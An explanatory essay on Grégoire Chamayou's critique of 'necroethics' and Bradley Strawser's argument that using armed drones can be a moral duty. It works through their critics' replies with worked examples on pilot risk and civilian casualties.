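# Grégoire Chamayou's critique of "necroethics" and the humanitarian case for drones

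## Who is Grégoire Chamayou, and what was he arguing against?

Grégoire Chamayou is a French philosopher whose book *Théorie du drone* (La Fabrique, April 2013) attacks the moral case for armed drones. An armed drone is an aircraft that carries cameras and weapons but no people, and its crew flies it remotely, often from thousands of kilometres away. The United States had been killing people with drones since late 2001, first in Afghanistan and then in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Meanwhile, a few academic philosophers had argued that drones were morally better than other weapons, and perhaps even that states ought to use them. Chamayou called their work "necroethics", meaning a moral philosophy that sets out how to kill well and so makes killing acceptable.

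### The author and the book

Chamayou is a philosophy researcher at the CNRS, France's national research centre, and works at the École normale supérieure in Lyon, according to Cairn.info's *Grégoire Chamayou*. He has translated the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz into French, and he directs Zones, an activist book series at the publisher La Découverte. Before he turned to drones, he mostly wrote about what powerful people do to the bodies of others. *Les Corps vils* (2008) covers experiments on humans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Les Chasses à l'homme* (2010, in English *Manhunts*) is a history of the hunting of people. Bérard (2011) writes in *Predatory Power* that it ranges from ancient slavery to undocumented immigrants today.

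*Théorie du drone* grew out of Chamayou's earlier book *Manhunts*. In a 2011 article for the newspaper *Libération*, he had already applied the idea of the manhunt to the pursuit of terrorists that George W. Bush launched after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who teaches ethics and the law of war to officer cadets at the French military academy Saint-Cyr, wrote a long and hostile review of *Théorie du drone*, first in French as *Idéologie du drone* (2013) and then in English. *An Ideology of the Drone* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2014), the English version, treats the book as a straight continuation of *Manhunts*, with the drone as the newest technique for tracking people down.

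Janet Lloyd's English translation came out in 2015 as *A Theory of the Drone* (New Press, United States) and *Drone Theory* (Penguin, London). Leonardo Eiff's Spanish translation, *Teoría del dron*, followed in Buenos Aires in 2016. Karakter has since published a Polish edition. In October 2026 the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* ran an extract, *Dwie hipotezy na temat psychiki pilotów dronów na wojnie*, on what remote killing does to pilots' minds. It appeared under a photograph of Ukrainian soldiers training with drones, in a war that began after Chamayou wrote the book. In November the magazine *Krytyka Polityczna* ran another extract, *Drony i kamikadze są jak dwa przeciwstawne wymiary moralnej wrażliwości*, which compares drones with suicide attacks.

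Chamayou wants the book to do philosophy and to serve a political cause, and he is open about both. The philosophical interest of the drone, for him, is that it upsets categories people normally use without thinking. If the pilot is in Nevada and the target is in Afghanistan, it is hard to say where the fighting takes place, whether the pilot can be brave, or whether "war" is the right word at all. Chamayou traces all of these puzzles to a single change, the loss of reciprocity: one side can kill and cannot be killed. The political purpose comes in a sentence that Hadfield, in *A Theory of the Drone*, her review of the translation, quotes: "What I have to say is openly polemical." He goes on to offer "discursive weapons" to anyone who wants to oppose the policy that the drone serves. (The French word is *outils*, tools. The weapons are the translator's.)

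Chamayou takes his method from Simone Weil, a French philosopher who wrote about war in the 1930s. Weil proposed to study war by starting with the means and asking what follows from using them, whatever the user intends. She thought that starting with the ends each side pursues was the worst approach. Chamayou applies her method to weapons. He examines how a weapon works and what is distinctive about it, then asks how it affects its users, the enemy, and the relation between them. He also asks how it affects the relation between a state and its own citizens, which may change when a government can fight without risking its soldiers. The question of whether the end justifies the means comes afterwards, if at all.

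Chamayou grants that strategists choose their equipment for reasons that matter, and he does not think that machines produce policies by themselves. But equipment outlasts the decision to buy it, and he points out that the surest way to make a strategic choice permanent is to invest in means that leave no other workable option.

Chamayou thought the philosophers who defended drones used a bad method, and he also suspected them of something worse. Asked why he had written the book, he told *Libération* in May 2013 that some philosophers in the United States and Israel "work hand in hand with the military" to justify assassinations, and that "when ethics is brought into a war, philosophy becomes a battlefield." Jeangène Vilmer, who quotes the interview and counts himself among the accused, answers that working with soldiers helps a philosopher avoid factual mistakes, and that objecting to someone's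 employer doesn't refute his argument. He is right about the second point, but it answers only the version of the charge that Chamayou gave in the interview.

### How a drone strike works

The American company General Atomics designed the Predator, the drone at the centre of Chamayou's book, for spying in the mid-1990s. Over Kosovo in 1999, it filmed targets and marked them with a laser so that F-16 jets could bomb them. Chamayou recounts that on 16 February 2001, a Predator at an air base in Nevada hit a target with a Hellfire, a missile made for destroying tanks. By the end of that year, Predators were firing Hellfires at people in Afghanistan. The later Reaper took over this job, which the Air Force calls "hunter-killer". Chamayou's favourite definition of a drone is a flying high-resolution video camera armed with missiles.

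The crew that Chamayou describes works at Creech Air Force Base, in the desert outside Las Vegas. A pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the camera, sit side by side and watch video sent by satellite. A mission coordinator, a safety observer and a team of video analysts watch the same video, and a ground force commander decides whether to attack. Most shifts are extremely dull. When a shift ends, another crew takes over the aircraft and the first drives home to the suburbs, about forty-five minutes away. Drones are "unmanned" only in the sense that nobody sits inside them. Jeangène Vilmer puts the ground staff needed to run four Reapers at around 160.

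In a drone strike, the sensor operator holds a laser on the target. Once mission commanders and military lawyers give their clearances, the pilot releases the missile and the sensor operator guides it in. *Theory of the drone 12*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, describes this sequence and adds that cloud, smoke, fog or dust can make the laser less accurate. The Air Force therefore also carries GPS-guided weapons, which are less accurate but work in any weather.

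Archers and gunners killed from far away long before there were drones, but the distance was between the weapon and the target. Chamayou thinks drones are new because they add thousands of kilometres between the trigger and the barrel. The weapon can be quite close to the person it kills while the person who fires it is on another continent. David Deptula, an Air Force officer whom Chamayou quotes, described the advantage as the ability to "project power without projecting vulnerability."

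The book opens with the case of a Predator crew at Creech who followed three vehicles through the Afghan province of Daikundi on the night of 20 February 2010. The military recorded their conversation. Just after one in the morning, Greenwich time, the coordinator relayed an analyst's report of at least one child near one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore and doubted it, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to call out children than guns. When the passengers stopped to pray, the coordinator took this as a sign that they were up to something. Three hours later the pilot described the group to the crews of two helicopters as about 21 men of fighting age with about three rifles. The helicopters fired, and about twenty minutes later the Predator crew made out women and children among the survivors.

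Chamayou prints this transcript almost without comment, and readers can easily miss that crewed helicopters, not the drone, attacked the convoy. The Predator had only one missile left, too few for three vehicles. Its crew's part in the disaster was to watch for more than three hours and supply a wrong description. This fits the book's account of the drone as an eye that became a weapon, but the opening example doesn't show anything special about drones as weapons.

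### The American campaign

Chamayou takes most of the book's facts from the United States because, he says, it had gone furthest in using armed drones. By his figures, the American armed forces owned more than 6,000 drones of all kinds, including over 160 Air Force Predators. The number of armed drone patrols had grown by 1,200 per cent between 2005 and 2011, and the country was training more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots combined.

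Some of these aircraft flew in zones of armed conflict, such as Afghanistan. Others struck in Somalia, Yemen and above all Pakistan, countries with which the United States was officially at peace. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the campaign in Pakistan. Chamayou gives an average of one strike there every four days, and estimates that between 2,640 and 3,474 people were killed there from 2004 to 2012. He warns that exact numbers are very hard to establish.

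Chamayou writes in the present tense of a strike every four days, or about ninety a year, a figure that Penguin's *Grégoire Chamayou* dates to 2011. Jeangène Vilmer counts 122 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, 73 in 2011, 48 in 2012 and 24 in 2013 up to the time he wrote. Chamayou's figure therefore describes the campaign near its height. In 2013, when his book appeared, the pace was closer to one strike a fortnight.

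Much of this was targeted killing, in which a state deliberately kills a person it has selected and does not hold in custody. In Chamayou's view, the Obama administration's unofficial answer to the scandals of torture and Guantánamo was to kill suspects rather than capture them. In May 2013, a month after the book came out, the American government acknowledged that drones had killed four American citizens, as the archive site Aphelis noted at the time.

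However, the CIA could not have named many of the people it killed in Pakistan. A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people, chosen because their behaviour looks like that of fighters. Jeangène Vilmer gives two examples from 2010. In January a strike hit a group of 17 men because observers had seen them training, doing push-ups and running. In March another hit a man who had twice met people in his car and had changed vehicles three times.

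Chamayou calls all this a manhunt, and his critic finds the word manipulative because it casts the target as a frightened animal and leaves out what he may have done. But Chamayou cites an earlier military use of the term. In a 2009 report for the Joint Special Operations University, an American military college, George Crawford proposed making manhunting a foundation of US strategy and setting up a national agency for it.

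Jeangène Vilmer's more serious complaint is about the title. He argues that the book is about American targeted killing and uses the drone as a stand-in for it. A state can also carry out targeted killings with aeroplanes, snipers, commandos or polonium. Drones also have other uses, and most of their missions are surveillance. In Libya in 2011, a French drone identified men firing rockets into inhabited areas, and fighter jets then attacked them. He says that calling such a book *Théorie du drone* is like calling a book about Russian cyberattacks a theory of the computer.

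This is a fair criticism of the title, although Chamayou limits himself in the introduction to armed flying drones and says where his examples come from. But Jeangène Vilmer overstates the case when he says that Chamayou has no interest in drones in lawful wars and looks only at the CIA's illegal killings. Chamayou also discusses the Daikundi attack, which was a military operation in Afghanistan.

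Jeangène Vilmer and Chamayou agree on a lot. Jeangène Vilmer describes the CIA's use of drones as illegal, and he thinks Chamayou's arguments against signature strikes are excellent. They disagree about whether the weapon is partly to blame. Jeangène Vilmer holds that people can use a needle imprecisely too, and that the fault lies with those who wrote the rules. Chamayou, following Weil, expects a means to shape what people do with it, so he would not accept that the policy can be separated so neatly from the machine.

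The evidence from other countries does not settle whether having armed drones leads a state to adopt targeted killing. Jeangène Vilmer observed that Britain had armed Reapers and had not taken up targeted killing, which was a good point in 2014. In August 2015 a British Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Britain was not then fighting a war. Britain can no longer serve as the counterexample, though one case does not prove the link.

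Jeangène Vilmer also cites Michael Walzer in support. Walzer, the best-known living theorist of just war, accepts drone strikes under strict conditions and condemns only their abuse. Yet in the passage Jeangène Vilmer quotes, Walzer says that because the technology is so good, the criteria for using it are "likely to be steadily relaxed." This concern that having a weapon changes people's judgement about when to use it is in line with Chamayou's own thinking.

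### The terms of the dispute

Both camps argue in the language of just war theory, which asks when going to war is justified and how a war may be fought. The rules on how to fight are called *jus in bello*. They bind every side whatever its cause, so even a soldier in a just war may not massacre villagers.

Two of these rules matter most for drones. Distinction requires that attacks be aimed only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. An officer who bombs an ammunition store, foreseeing that a passer-by may die, has respected distinction, and whether he has respected proportionality depends on the store's military value. If he flattens a street to kill one sentry, he has violated proportionality, even though he aimed at a combatant.

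Chamayou writes that the drone is a coward's weapon by the usual standard of courage, yet its defenders call it the most ethical weapon humanity has known. They give two reasons. The first is that using drones can be a duty, because a state should not expose its own people to deadly risks that a just task does not require. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued this in his 2010 paper "Moral Predators". The second is that drones are humane because they are precise, and so kill fewer bystanders than the weapons a state would otherwise use.

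## Why did Bradley Strawser argue that using drones can be a duty?

Bradley Strawser spent eight years on active duty in the US Air Force, including time as an anti-terrorism officer and teaching philosophy at the Air Force Academy, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*. He published "Moral Predators" in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2010, before finishing his doctorate, and later took a post at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. In a 2012 *New York Times* article reposted by Innovation Toronto, he said he began with "ethical doubts and concerns". Most critics of drones questioned a state's right to kill without risk, but Strawser asked what could entitle a state to expose its own pilots to unnecessary risk.

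### The argument

Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, uses an example to explain why Strawser's starting point is hard to deny. If a police department has a robot that can defuse bombs as well as a person can, sending a person would be wrong.

Strawser calls that starting point the principle of unnecessary risk. Under this principle, as quoted in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022), anyone who orders someone else to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that doesn't violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. The means must also not expose the subordinate to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal "in some way that cannot be gained via less risky means."

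The argument for drones then runs as follows.

1. It is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk for a good goal if a safer and equally just means would achieve it.
2. Military and political leaders therefore have a duty to protect anyone who is carrying out a justified act, as far as they can without hindering that person from acting justly.
3. A drone removes the pilot from the aircraft, and with the pilot almost all of the risk of flying the mission.
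4. So if a drone can do a justified job as well as a crewed aircraft, leaders must use the drone.

Strawser places the burden of proof on whoever orders a pilot to risk death. The order needs "some strong countervailing reason", and anyone who thinks drones are dishonourable has to explain why honour is a strong enough reason to risk a pilot's life.

### The conditions

The principle applies only when the act is already justified. It is a rule for choosing among means to a good goal, so a commander can't use it to show that the goal is good. This argument gives a state fighting an unjust war no duty to use drones, even to protect its pilots.

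Using the drone must also not significantly reduce military capability or in any way weaken adherence to distinction or proportionality. As The Brooklyn Rail (2016) fairly paraphrases it, planners must move their people as far from danger as they can if distance harms neither military capability nor the protection of non-combatants.

For Strawser, a commander may have to accept a slightly less effective weapon to protect the pilot, but never one that is even slightly worse at sparing civilians. He needs the stricter rule for civilians because an air force can always protect its pilots by shifting the danger onto the people below, for instance by bombing from higher up.

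Strawser's conclusion depends on a factual claim, that drone strikes satisfy the principles of distinction and proportionality at least as well as the alternatives do. The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024) lists the evidence he offers. He quotes statistics according to which drones killed far fewer non-combatants per combatant than conventional forces did. He expects better targeting because drones fly lower than crewed aircraft. He also cites a missile maker's claim of "urban warfare precision" for a weapon that the operator can steer after launch.

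### A worked example

An army fighting a just defensive war wants to destroy an enemy ammunition store, which is a legitimate target. It can send a crewed jet or a drone. The table uses invented numbers to compare the jet with four drones that perform differently.

| Option | Expected pilot deaths | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of destroying the store | Duty to use the drone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
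| Crewed jet | 0.02 | 1.00 | 90% | (baseline) |
| Drone A | 0 | 1.00 | 90% | Yes |
| Drone B | 0 | 0.60 | 90% | Yes |
| Drone C | 0 | 1.01 | 90% | No |
| Drone D | 0 | 1.00 | 40% | No |

For Strawser, Drone A is the clearest case of a duty to use a drone. It is no better for civilians than the jet, but the commander must still use it because the jet exposes a pilot to a one-in-fifty chance of death without any added benefit. There is no such duty to use Drone D, because it loses too much capability.

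Counting everyone, the jet kills 1.02 people on average and drone C kills 1.01, so a commander who simply added up lives would send the drone. But drone C saves the pilot while killing more civilians on average than the jet. If any rise in civilian deaths counts as weaker adherence to the rules, as Strawser's strict wording suggests, the duty to use the drone lapses. He is therefore not offering a lesser-evil argument, which would justify the drone because the alternatives do more harm overall.

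If the army is the aggressor, the last column becomes "No", whatever the other figures are. The table also leaves out the option of not attacking.

### The objections Strawser answers

Some critics feared that piloted drones would lead to fully autonomous weapons, which would attack without human control. Strawser treats these as a separate subject. He sees no proof that one must lead to the other, and he recommends that Western states ban autonomous weapons while continuing to develop piloted drones. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) nevertheless uses his principle to support autonomous weapons. This use is odd where the alternative is a piloted drone, because the crew is already out of danger and removing their control would not make them safer.

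Another worry is that killing people during the day and going to a child's football match in the evening might damage the crews, or that killing might feel like a video game to them. Strawser replies that people who aren't in danger have less temptation to break the rules and more time to check a target. Because the aircraft records everything, a team of officers and lawyers could supervise each decision to kill. If the problem is going home from the war every day, the air force can move the crews closer to it.

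The Daikundi attack counts against part of this. The Predator crew was safe and had plenty of time and a team of analysts, but still misjudged who was in the convoy. One case doesn't refute a claim about tendencies, but it shows that safety and time are not enough to prevent such mistakes. Van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, thinks the large team may even make things worse. He calls the result "bureaucratic killing", in which nobody feels fully responsible.

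Much like Jeangène Vilmer, Strawser separates the policy of assassination from the machine, arguing that if a targeted killing is wrong, it is wrong with any weapon. He also takes up the related complaint that people in the countries under attack see drones as cowardly and turn against the side that uses them. He first answers "So be it," but then concedes that a military shouldn't use drones if studies showed that they made it harder to win over the population.

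He could hardly avoid this concession, because if using drones loses the war, they have failed on capability. Olsthoorn reports a Pakistani Taliban commander's boast that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. The commander had reason to exaggerate, but an effect of this kind would cancel the duty to use drones.

The last of these objections is that drones make war too easy to start. Strawser replies that any technological advantage makes fighting more attractive by making victory more likely, yet nobody concludes that armies should give up all their advantages. Jenkins adds that easier war is sometimes good, as it would have been in Rwanda in 1994, when outside force might have stopped a genocide.

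Van der Linden has a better case here than either of them allows. NATO needed no troops on the ground in Libya in 2011, partly because of drones, and he thinks this helped President Obama announce the intervention without seeking approval from Congress. He worries that a government with drones may get into more wars that it shouldn't fight, even if each drone flight is safer than the jet flight it replaces. Strawser misses this effect because he compares means one mission at a time. But his principle does exclude means that "make the world worse", so a defender of the principle could accept van der Linden's point and conclude that the duty is weaker than Strawser thought.

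### Is it unfair to kill without risk?

The objection people feel most strongly is that one side takes all the risk. Strawser replies that a just fighter has no "chivalrous reason" to level the playing field. If A fights for a just cause and B for an unjust one, A does not have to give B a minimum chance of killing him.

The opposing view rests on the traditional idea that soldiers on both sides are moral equals because each threatens the other, so each may kill in self-defence. If one side faces no threat, it seems to lose its licence to kill. Van der Linden wants an international ban on armed drones, but he rejects a version of this argument by M. Shane Riza, a US Air Force pilot. An aggressor doesn't gain a moral right to kill his victims when they shoot back. If a drone operator would do wrong by killing someone in an unjust campaign, killing the same person in a gunfight would be just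 as wrong.

This seems right, and it doesn't refute Strawser's reply. But the reply applies only to the side whose cause is just. Both sides in a war usually believe their cause is just, and the law gives their soldiers the same rights. So nobody can use the reply to defend a drone campaign without first showing that the campaign is just. Van der Linden grants that ground troops in Pakistan would probably have killed more civilians than drones did, but he sees no justification for American force of either kind there. If he is correct, Strawser's principle creates no duty to use drones in Pakistan.

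Michael Walzer has a different reason for wanting soldiers to take risks. He thinks they must try to prevent civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them, and must accept some danger to themselves in doing so. Olsthoorn notes that NATO lost nobody in the Kosovo war of 1999, while about 500 civilians died, and that its bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, where it was more dangerous. A drone can fly low without endangering a pilot. Olsthoorn argues that rejecting drones because their operators face no risk could mean putting both pilots and civilians in more danger just to prove the pilots' valour.

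Olsthoorn then raises the objection that most weakens the duty claim in practice, which is that states also use drones where they would never send a crewed aircraft, as in Pakistan and Yemen. Drone strikes there should be compared with using no force at all, and they cause more civilian deaths than that. In the invented example, drone B saves 0.40 civilian lives if the commander would otherwise have sent the jet, but adds 0.60 civilian deaths if he would otherwise not have attacked. Strawser can answer that his first condition already covers this, since the strike must be justified before anyone chooses the aircraft. That answer is sound, but it means his argument doesn't address the hardest question about these campaigns, which is whether the strikes are justified at all.

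Some philosophers feel that something is wrong with riskless killing even though they can't find a good argument against it. Robert Sparrow, whom van der Linden quotes, calls this a powerful intuition that is "remarkably hard to unpack." Sparrow (2013), *War without virtue?*, examines what happens to the warrior's virtues when soldiers fight from a desk. Strawser admits some sympathy with the feeling but doesn't consider it an argument.

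Van der Linden tries to supply the argument. Ships' crews fire cruise missiles at almost no risk to themselves, and people find this much less disturbing, so he concludes that the lack of risk can't be why drones disturb them. He thinks the reason is that drone crews watch their targets. In August 2009 an American drone killed Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, on a roof where he was receiving an intravenous drip with his family around him. Van der Linden says the crew saw a sick man and killed him as a person, although soldiers may attack people only as threats. If he is right, such strikes violate "the demands of justice", and Strawser's principle rules them out. A difficulty for his theory is that the same hours of watching give a crew its best chance to check that it has the right man and to wait until his family has left.

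Salon (2012) grants that artillery crews have long killed from a safe distance, but objects that someone who notices a drone overhead cannot surrender to it. This objection matters for the comparison with policing that Strawser used to answer the charge of unfairness, as reported in Drone Wars UK's *Reflecting on the recent rash of writing on morality and drones* (2012). Nobody thinks police officers should give criminals a fair fight, but they are also supposed to arrest people when they can. Enemark (2023) asks whether the risk-free violence of the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 is war, policing or punishment. If it is policing, respecting distinction and proportionality isn't enough to make it permissible, and Strawser's conditions are too weak.

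### A duty to civilians instead

The lawyer Oren Gross reaches a similar conclusion from the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their weapons so as to spare civilians. In *The New Way of War*, Gross (2016) argues that if drones are more precise and less deadly to bystanders, a military that has them may be legally bound to use them. He admits that no treaty or established custom specifically requires this, and he derives the duty by interpreting the general rules.

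Gross's duty rests mainly on the safety of civilians, so he would have little reason to favor drone A, which saves no civilian lives. The duty also binds both sides, so an aggressor must take precautions too, whereas Strawser's principle gives an aggressor no duty to use drones.

Gross acknowledges difficulties with such a duty. An army attacking troops in an empty desert doesn't need precision. Even in a city, a helicopter's unguided cannon can be more accurate than a Hellfire missile when dust or glass scatters the laser. Poor states can't afford drones, so the duty would have to vary with a state's means, and then a rich state could escape it by not buying any. If the duty extends to buying drones, Gross wonders whether states that have the technology must share it with those that don't. Strawser faces part of the same problem, because a leader who must use the safer aircraft when it is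 available can't easily be free not to buy it.

### "It's all upside"

Strawser became widely known on 2 August 2012, through The Guardian's *The philosopher making the moral case for US drones*. "It's all upside. There's no downside," he told the newspaper, in a passage preserved by News Sniffer, a site that records changes to news articles. He added that all the empirical evidence showed drones "tend to be more accurate." In the paper, how well drones spare civilians was a condition that someone had to check, but in the interview he treated it as already checked.

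Strawser said that the profile had misrepresented him, and four days later *The Guardian* published his clarification, "The morality of drone warfare revisited". He separated two questions that he thought people were confusing: whether the United States should be carrying out these killings, and whether drones are a good way to carry them out. He wrote that someone who objects to the killings should object to the policy. The Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* quotes this and replies that the abstract question is a distraction, because it has no importance apart from the policy under which drones are used.

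That goes too far, since an officer choosing between two aircraft does need an answer. But conditional arguments are easy to misuse, because readers tend to remember the conclusion and forget the "if". The historian Mark LeVine attacked Strawser's reasoning in TRANSCEND Media Service's *When Philosophers Join the Kill Chain*, under the heading "All things equal?". In *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (2012), the philosopher Chris Bertram thought much of LeVine's article would grate with philosophers, but singled out the point about conditionals for discussion.

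Strawser argued that using drones is a duty only if the military action is just. The profile describes him as an opponent of Guantánamo who considered the invasion of Iraq unjust. By his own principle, the United States therefore had no duty to use drones in that invasion.

Strawser later edited *Killing by Remote Control* (2013), a collection on the ethics of drones that includes Sparrow's essay on the warrior's virtues. In a Naval Postgraduate School article about the book, he rejected the old idea that soldiers should fight and die without asking why, and said officers need to think about "the morality of the wars in which they fight."

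## What does Chamayou mean by "necroethics", and does the charge hold?

Chamayou defines necroethics as a doctrine of killing well, whereas philosophers have traditionally treated ethics as a doctrine of living well and dying well. Its practitioners examine procedures for killing people and then give them a flattering moral assessment. The word recalls Achille Mbembe's 2003 essay "Necropolitics", as the geographer Derek Gregory points out in Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 11*. Mbembe argued that sovereignty ultimately lies in the power to dictate who may live and who must die. Chamayou is writing about the people who supply reasons for using that power.

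Chamayou accuses the philosophers who defend drones of making false claims, such as that a weapon can be humanitarian. He also objects to how they write, and says that necroethics is perhaps above all a style. This second complaint is harder to answer, because a philosopher could be right about everything concerning drones and still, in his view, write about killing in the wrong way.

### From Kosovo to Gaza

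Chamayou traces this ethics back to NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. Commanders forbade pilots to fly below 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres), which kept them out of reach of anti-aircraft fire. Wesley Clark, the general in charge, explained that nothing would have hurt public support for the campaign more than news that NATO had lost ten aircraft in two days. Crews flew 38,004 sorties in 78 days, and no crew member died.

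NATO officials admitted to Amnesty International that from that height a crew could confirm it had found its assigned target, but couldn't tell whether civilians had since gathered nearby. The crew therefore couldn't call off an attack that had become unlawful. Chamayou concludes that NATO valued a Kosovar civilian's life below an American soldier's, in a war meant to protect Kosovar civilians. The political philosopher Jean Bethke Elshtain, whom he quotes, similarly complained that the United States had given combatants the immunity that belongs to non-combatants.

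Chamayou finds the theory behind this practice in a 2005 article, "Military Ethics of Fighting Terror". Asa Kasher, one of its authors, is a philosopher at Tel Aviv University who had drafted an ethical code for the Israeli army. The other, Amos Yadlin, then commanded Israel's College of National Defense. They rank the duties of a state that is fighting terrorism. In descending order, it must minimise harm to:

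1. its own citizens who are not combatants;
2. foreigners who are not involved in terror and live under its effective control;
3. its own combatants;
4. foreigners who are not involved in terror and live outside its effective control;
5. foreigners who are indirectly involved in terror.

Foreigners directly involved in terror come last, and the state may injure or kill them "as required". Just war theory traditionally puts the protection of all civilians ahead of that of soldiers, but Kasher and Yadlin put a state's own soldiers ahead of innocent foreigners in places the state doesn't control.

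They offer two reasons. A soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, so the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. And a state that doesn't control an area isn't responsible for terrorists there living among other people. Khalidi (2010), in *"The Most Moral Army in the World"?*, answers both. If a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, it is equal to a civilian's, not more important. And someone who endangers a bystander can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't put the bystander there.

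Khalidi also argues that Israel does control Gaza, given its occupation since 1967 and its blockade. Kasher and Yadlin (2016) insist in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* that Israel has no effective control there, even during large operations. They hold the terrorists primarily responsible when civilians near them die.

The best-known reply came from Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer in May 2009, after the first Gaza war. They proposed that an army should take the same care around foreign civilians as it would around its own citizens. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) applies this rule to a commander deciding how much civilian harm a target justifies, who must imagine that the people at risk are his compatriots. The article finds the rule valuable but insufficient, and sometimes misleading.

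In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin denied that they put "our" soldiers above "their" civilians. But the denial holds only for territory under the state's control. Elsewhere, they write, once an army has made effective efforts to reduce harm, the state has no justification for endangering its troops to spare the civilians who remain. Their example of such efforts is the more than 150,000 warning phone calls made during the Gaza operation. Margalit and Walzer reply that some people never leave, however many warnings they get, because they are sick, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. An army has to find out who is still there, and this will probably put soldiers at risk.

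Strawser doesn't fit easily into this line of descent. His rule forbids drone C in the earlier ammunition-store example, because it protects the pilot but kills slightly more civilians than the jet. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking puts the pilot's safety first if the civilians live outside the state's control, so the commander should presumably send drone C.

Chamayou concedes that Strawser differs from Kasher and Yadlin here, but he still sees a connection. If drones protect pilots without adding to the danger for civilians, nobody needs to defend a ranking like Kasher and Yadlin's. Kasher seems to agree, since Geographical Imaginations reports that he wrote in Strawser's 2013 collection that using drones "circumvents such difficulties". So Kasher and Strawser both see drones as a way to avoid the same problem, but they don't share a doctrine. Strawser is closer to Walzer, who accepted that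 technology that posed no risk to one's own soldiers would be entirely justified if it also posed no risk to civilians on the other side.

Still, Strawser asks for less than Walzer does. A drone passes his test on civilian harm if it is no worse for civilians than the aircraft it replaces. If that aircraft is a jet flying at 15,000 feet, its altitude already makes the pilot safer by putting the people below at greater risk, and a drone that kills just as many of them still passes. Chamayou notices that Strawser's condition only forbids making things worse, but he doesn't develop this objection, which is better than the one based on the line of descent. To answer it, Strawser would have to say that "the demands of justice" already rule out the high-flying jet as a standard of comparison.

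### Whose lives do drones save?

Chamayou next attacks the phrase "humanitarian weapon". Humanitarian work means caring for people in distress, and he can't see how a lethal weapon could do that. His main example is "Drones Save Lives, American and Other", a short article that the political scientist Avery Plaw wrote for a *New York Times* debate in September 2012. Chamayou takes the American lives in the title to be those of soldiers who no longer have to risk their lives in combat. He compares the article with a 1997 magazine headline about pilotless aircraft, "Nobody dies, except the enemy."

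Gregory thinks this misreads Plaw, who was writing about civilians in the United States whom al-Qaeda might attack. The "other" lives belong to people near the targets, and Plaw claims that drones harm fewer of them than other ways of reaching al-Qaeda would. The two readings need different evidence, because a drone obviously spares its pilot, but whether it spares somebody in New York depends on what the person it killed would have done. Gregory doubts that the Taliban and similar groups posed much of a threat to people on other continents.

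The misreading also affects Chamayou's argument that the power claiming to save lives with drones is saving them from itself. This is wrong about the Americans Plaw had in mind, who were in danger from al-Qaeda. But it is right about the bystanders in Pakistan, at least if the bigger bomb they escaped would also have been American, because a country doesn't save people by choosing a less deadly way to attack.

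Jeangène Vilmer replies that nobody calls drones humanitarian, only more humanitarian than other weapons. It is untrue that nobody calls them humanitarian, since Chamayou quotes 2010 testimony to Congress that called them a major advance in humanitarian technology. But the comparison with other weapons is a good reply. International humanitarian law bans some weapons, including chemical weapons, landmines and expanding bullets, because of what they do to people. It also forbids unnecessary suffering, which would make no sense if all ways of killing were equally bad. Anyone who supports these rules has to admit that one weapon can be more humane than another. Chamayou can admit this without giving up his main point, because the fact that a weapon is less cruel than poison gas is not a reason to attack anyone with it.

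Jeangène Vilmer also objects that one of Chamayou's arguments relies on a pun. The French *humain* means both "human" and "humane", and Chamayou asks how a machine with no human on board can be the most *humain* way to kill. Jeangène Vilmer replies that, by this reasoning, the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro would be inhumane, and the bombers that destroyed Dresden would deserve some credit for having people on board. The objection is right, but Chamayou's critique loses little without the pun.

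### The option of not attacking

Defenders of drones argue that they are the lesser evil because they do less harm than the alternatives. Chamayou borrows his suspicion of such arguments from the architect Eyal Weizman and from Hannah Arendt. Weizman describes a present obsessed with calculations that slightly moderate the evils it has itself caused. Arendt warned that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget "that they chose evil." Neither remark shows that choosing the lesser evil is wrong. Chamayou's own, more precise objection, which Olsthoorn also makes, is that without drones the state might not have attacked at all. Chamayou adds that its other weapons would have killed many more bystanders, and the damage to its reputation might have stopped it from using them.

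The ammunition-store example shows what this changes. On average, the jet kills one civilian and drone B kills 0.60, and each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the store. Suppose the enemy will use the shells to kill innocent people on the other side if the store survives. The table adds those deaths to the deaths from the attack, leaving out the small risk to the jet's pilot.

| Option | Total deaths if an intact store would cost 0.5 lives | Total deaths if an intact store would cost 2 lives |
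|---|---|---|
| Crewed jet | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Drone B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| No strike | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The drone does better than the jet in both columns. But if leaving the store alone would lead to only half a death on average, not attacking is better than using either aircraft. The commander can't decide whether to attack just by knowing which aircraft is safer for civilians.

The example also shows that some of the extra attacks drones make possible may be justified, which is awkward for Chamayou. If leaving the store intact would lead to exactly one death, the totals are 1.10 for the jet, 1.00 for no strike and 0.70 for the drone. The commander would then be right to attack the store if he had the drone, but not if he had only a jet.

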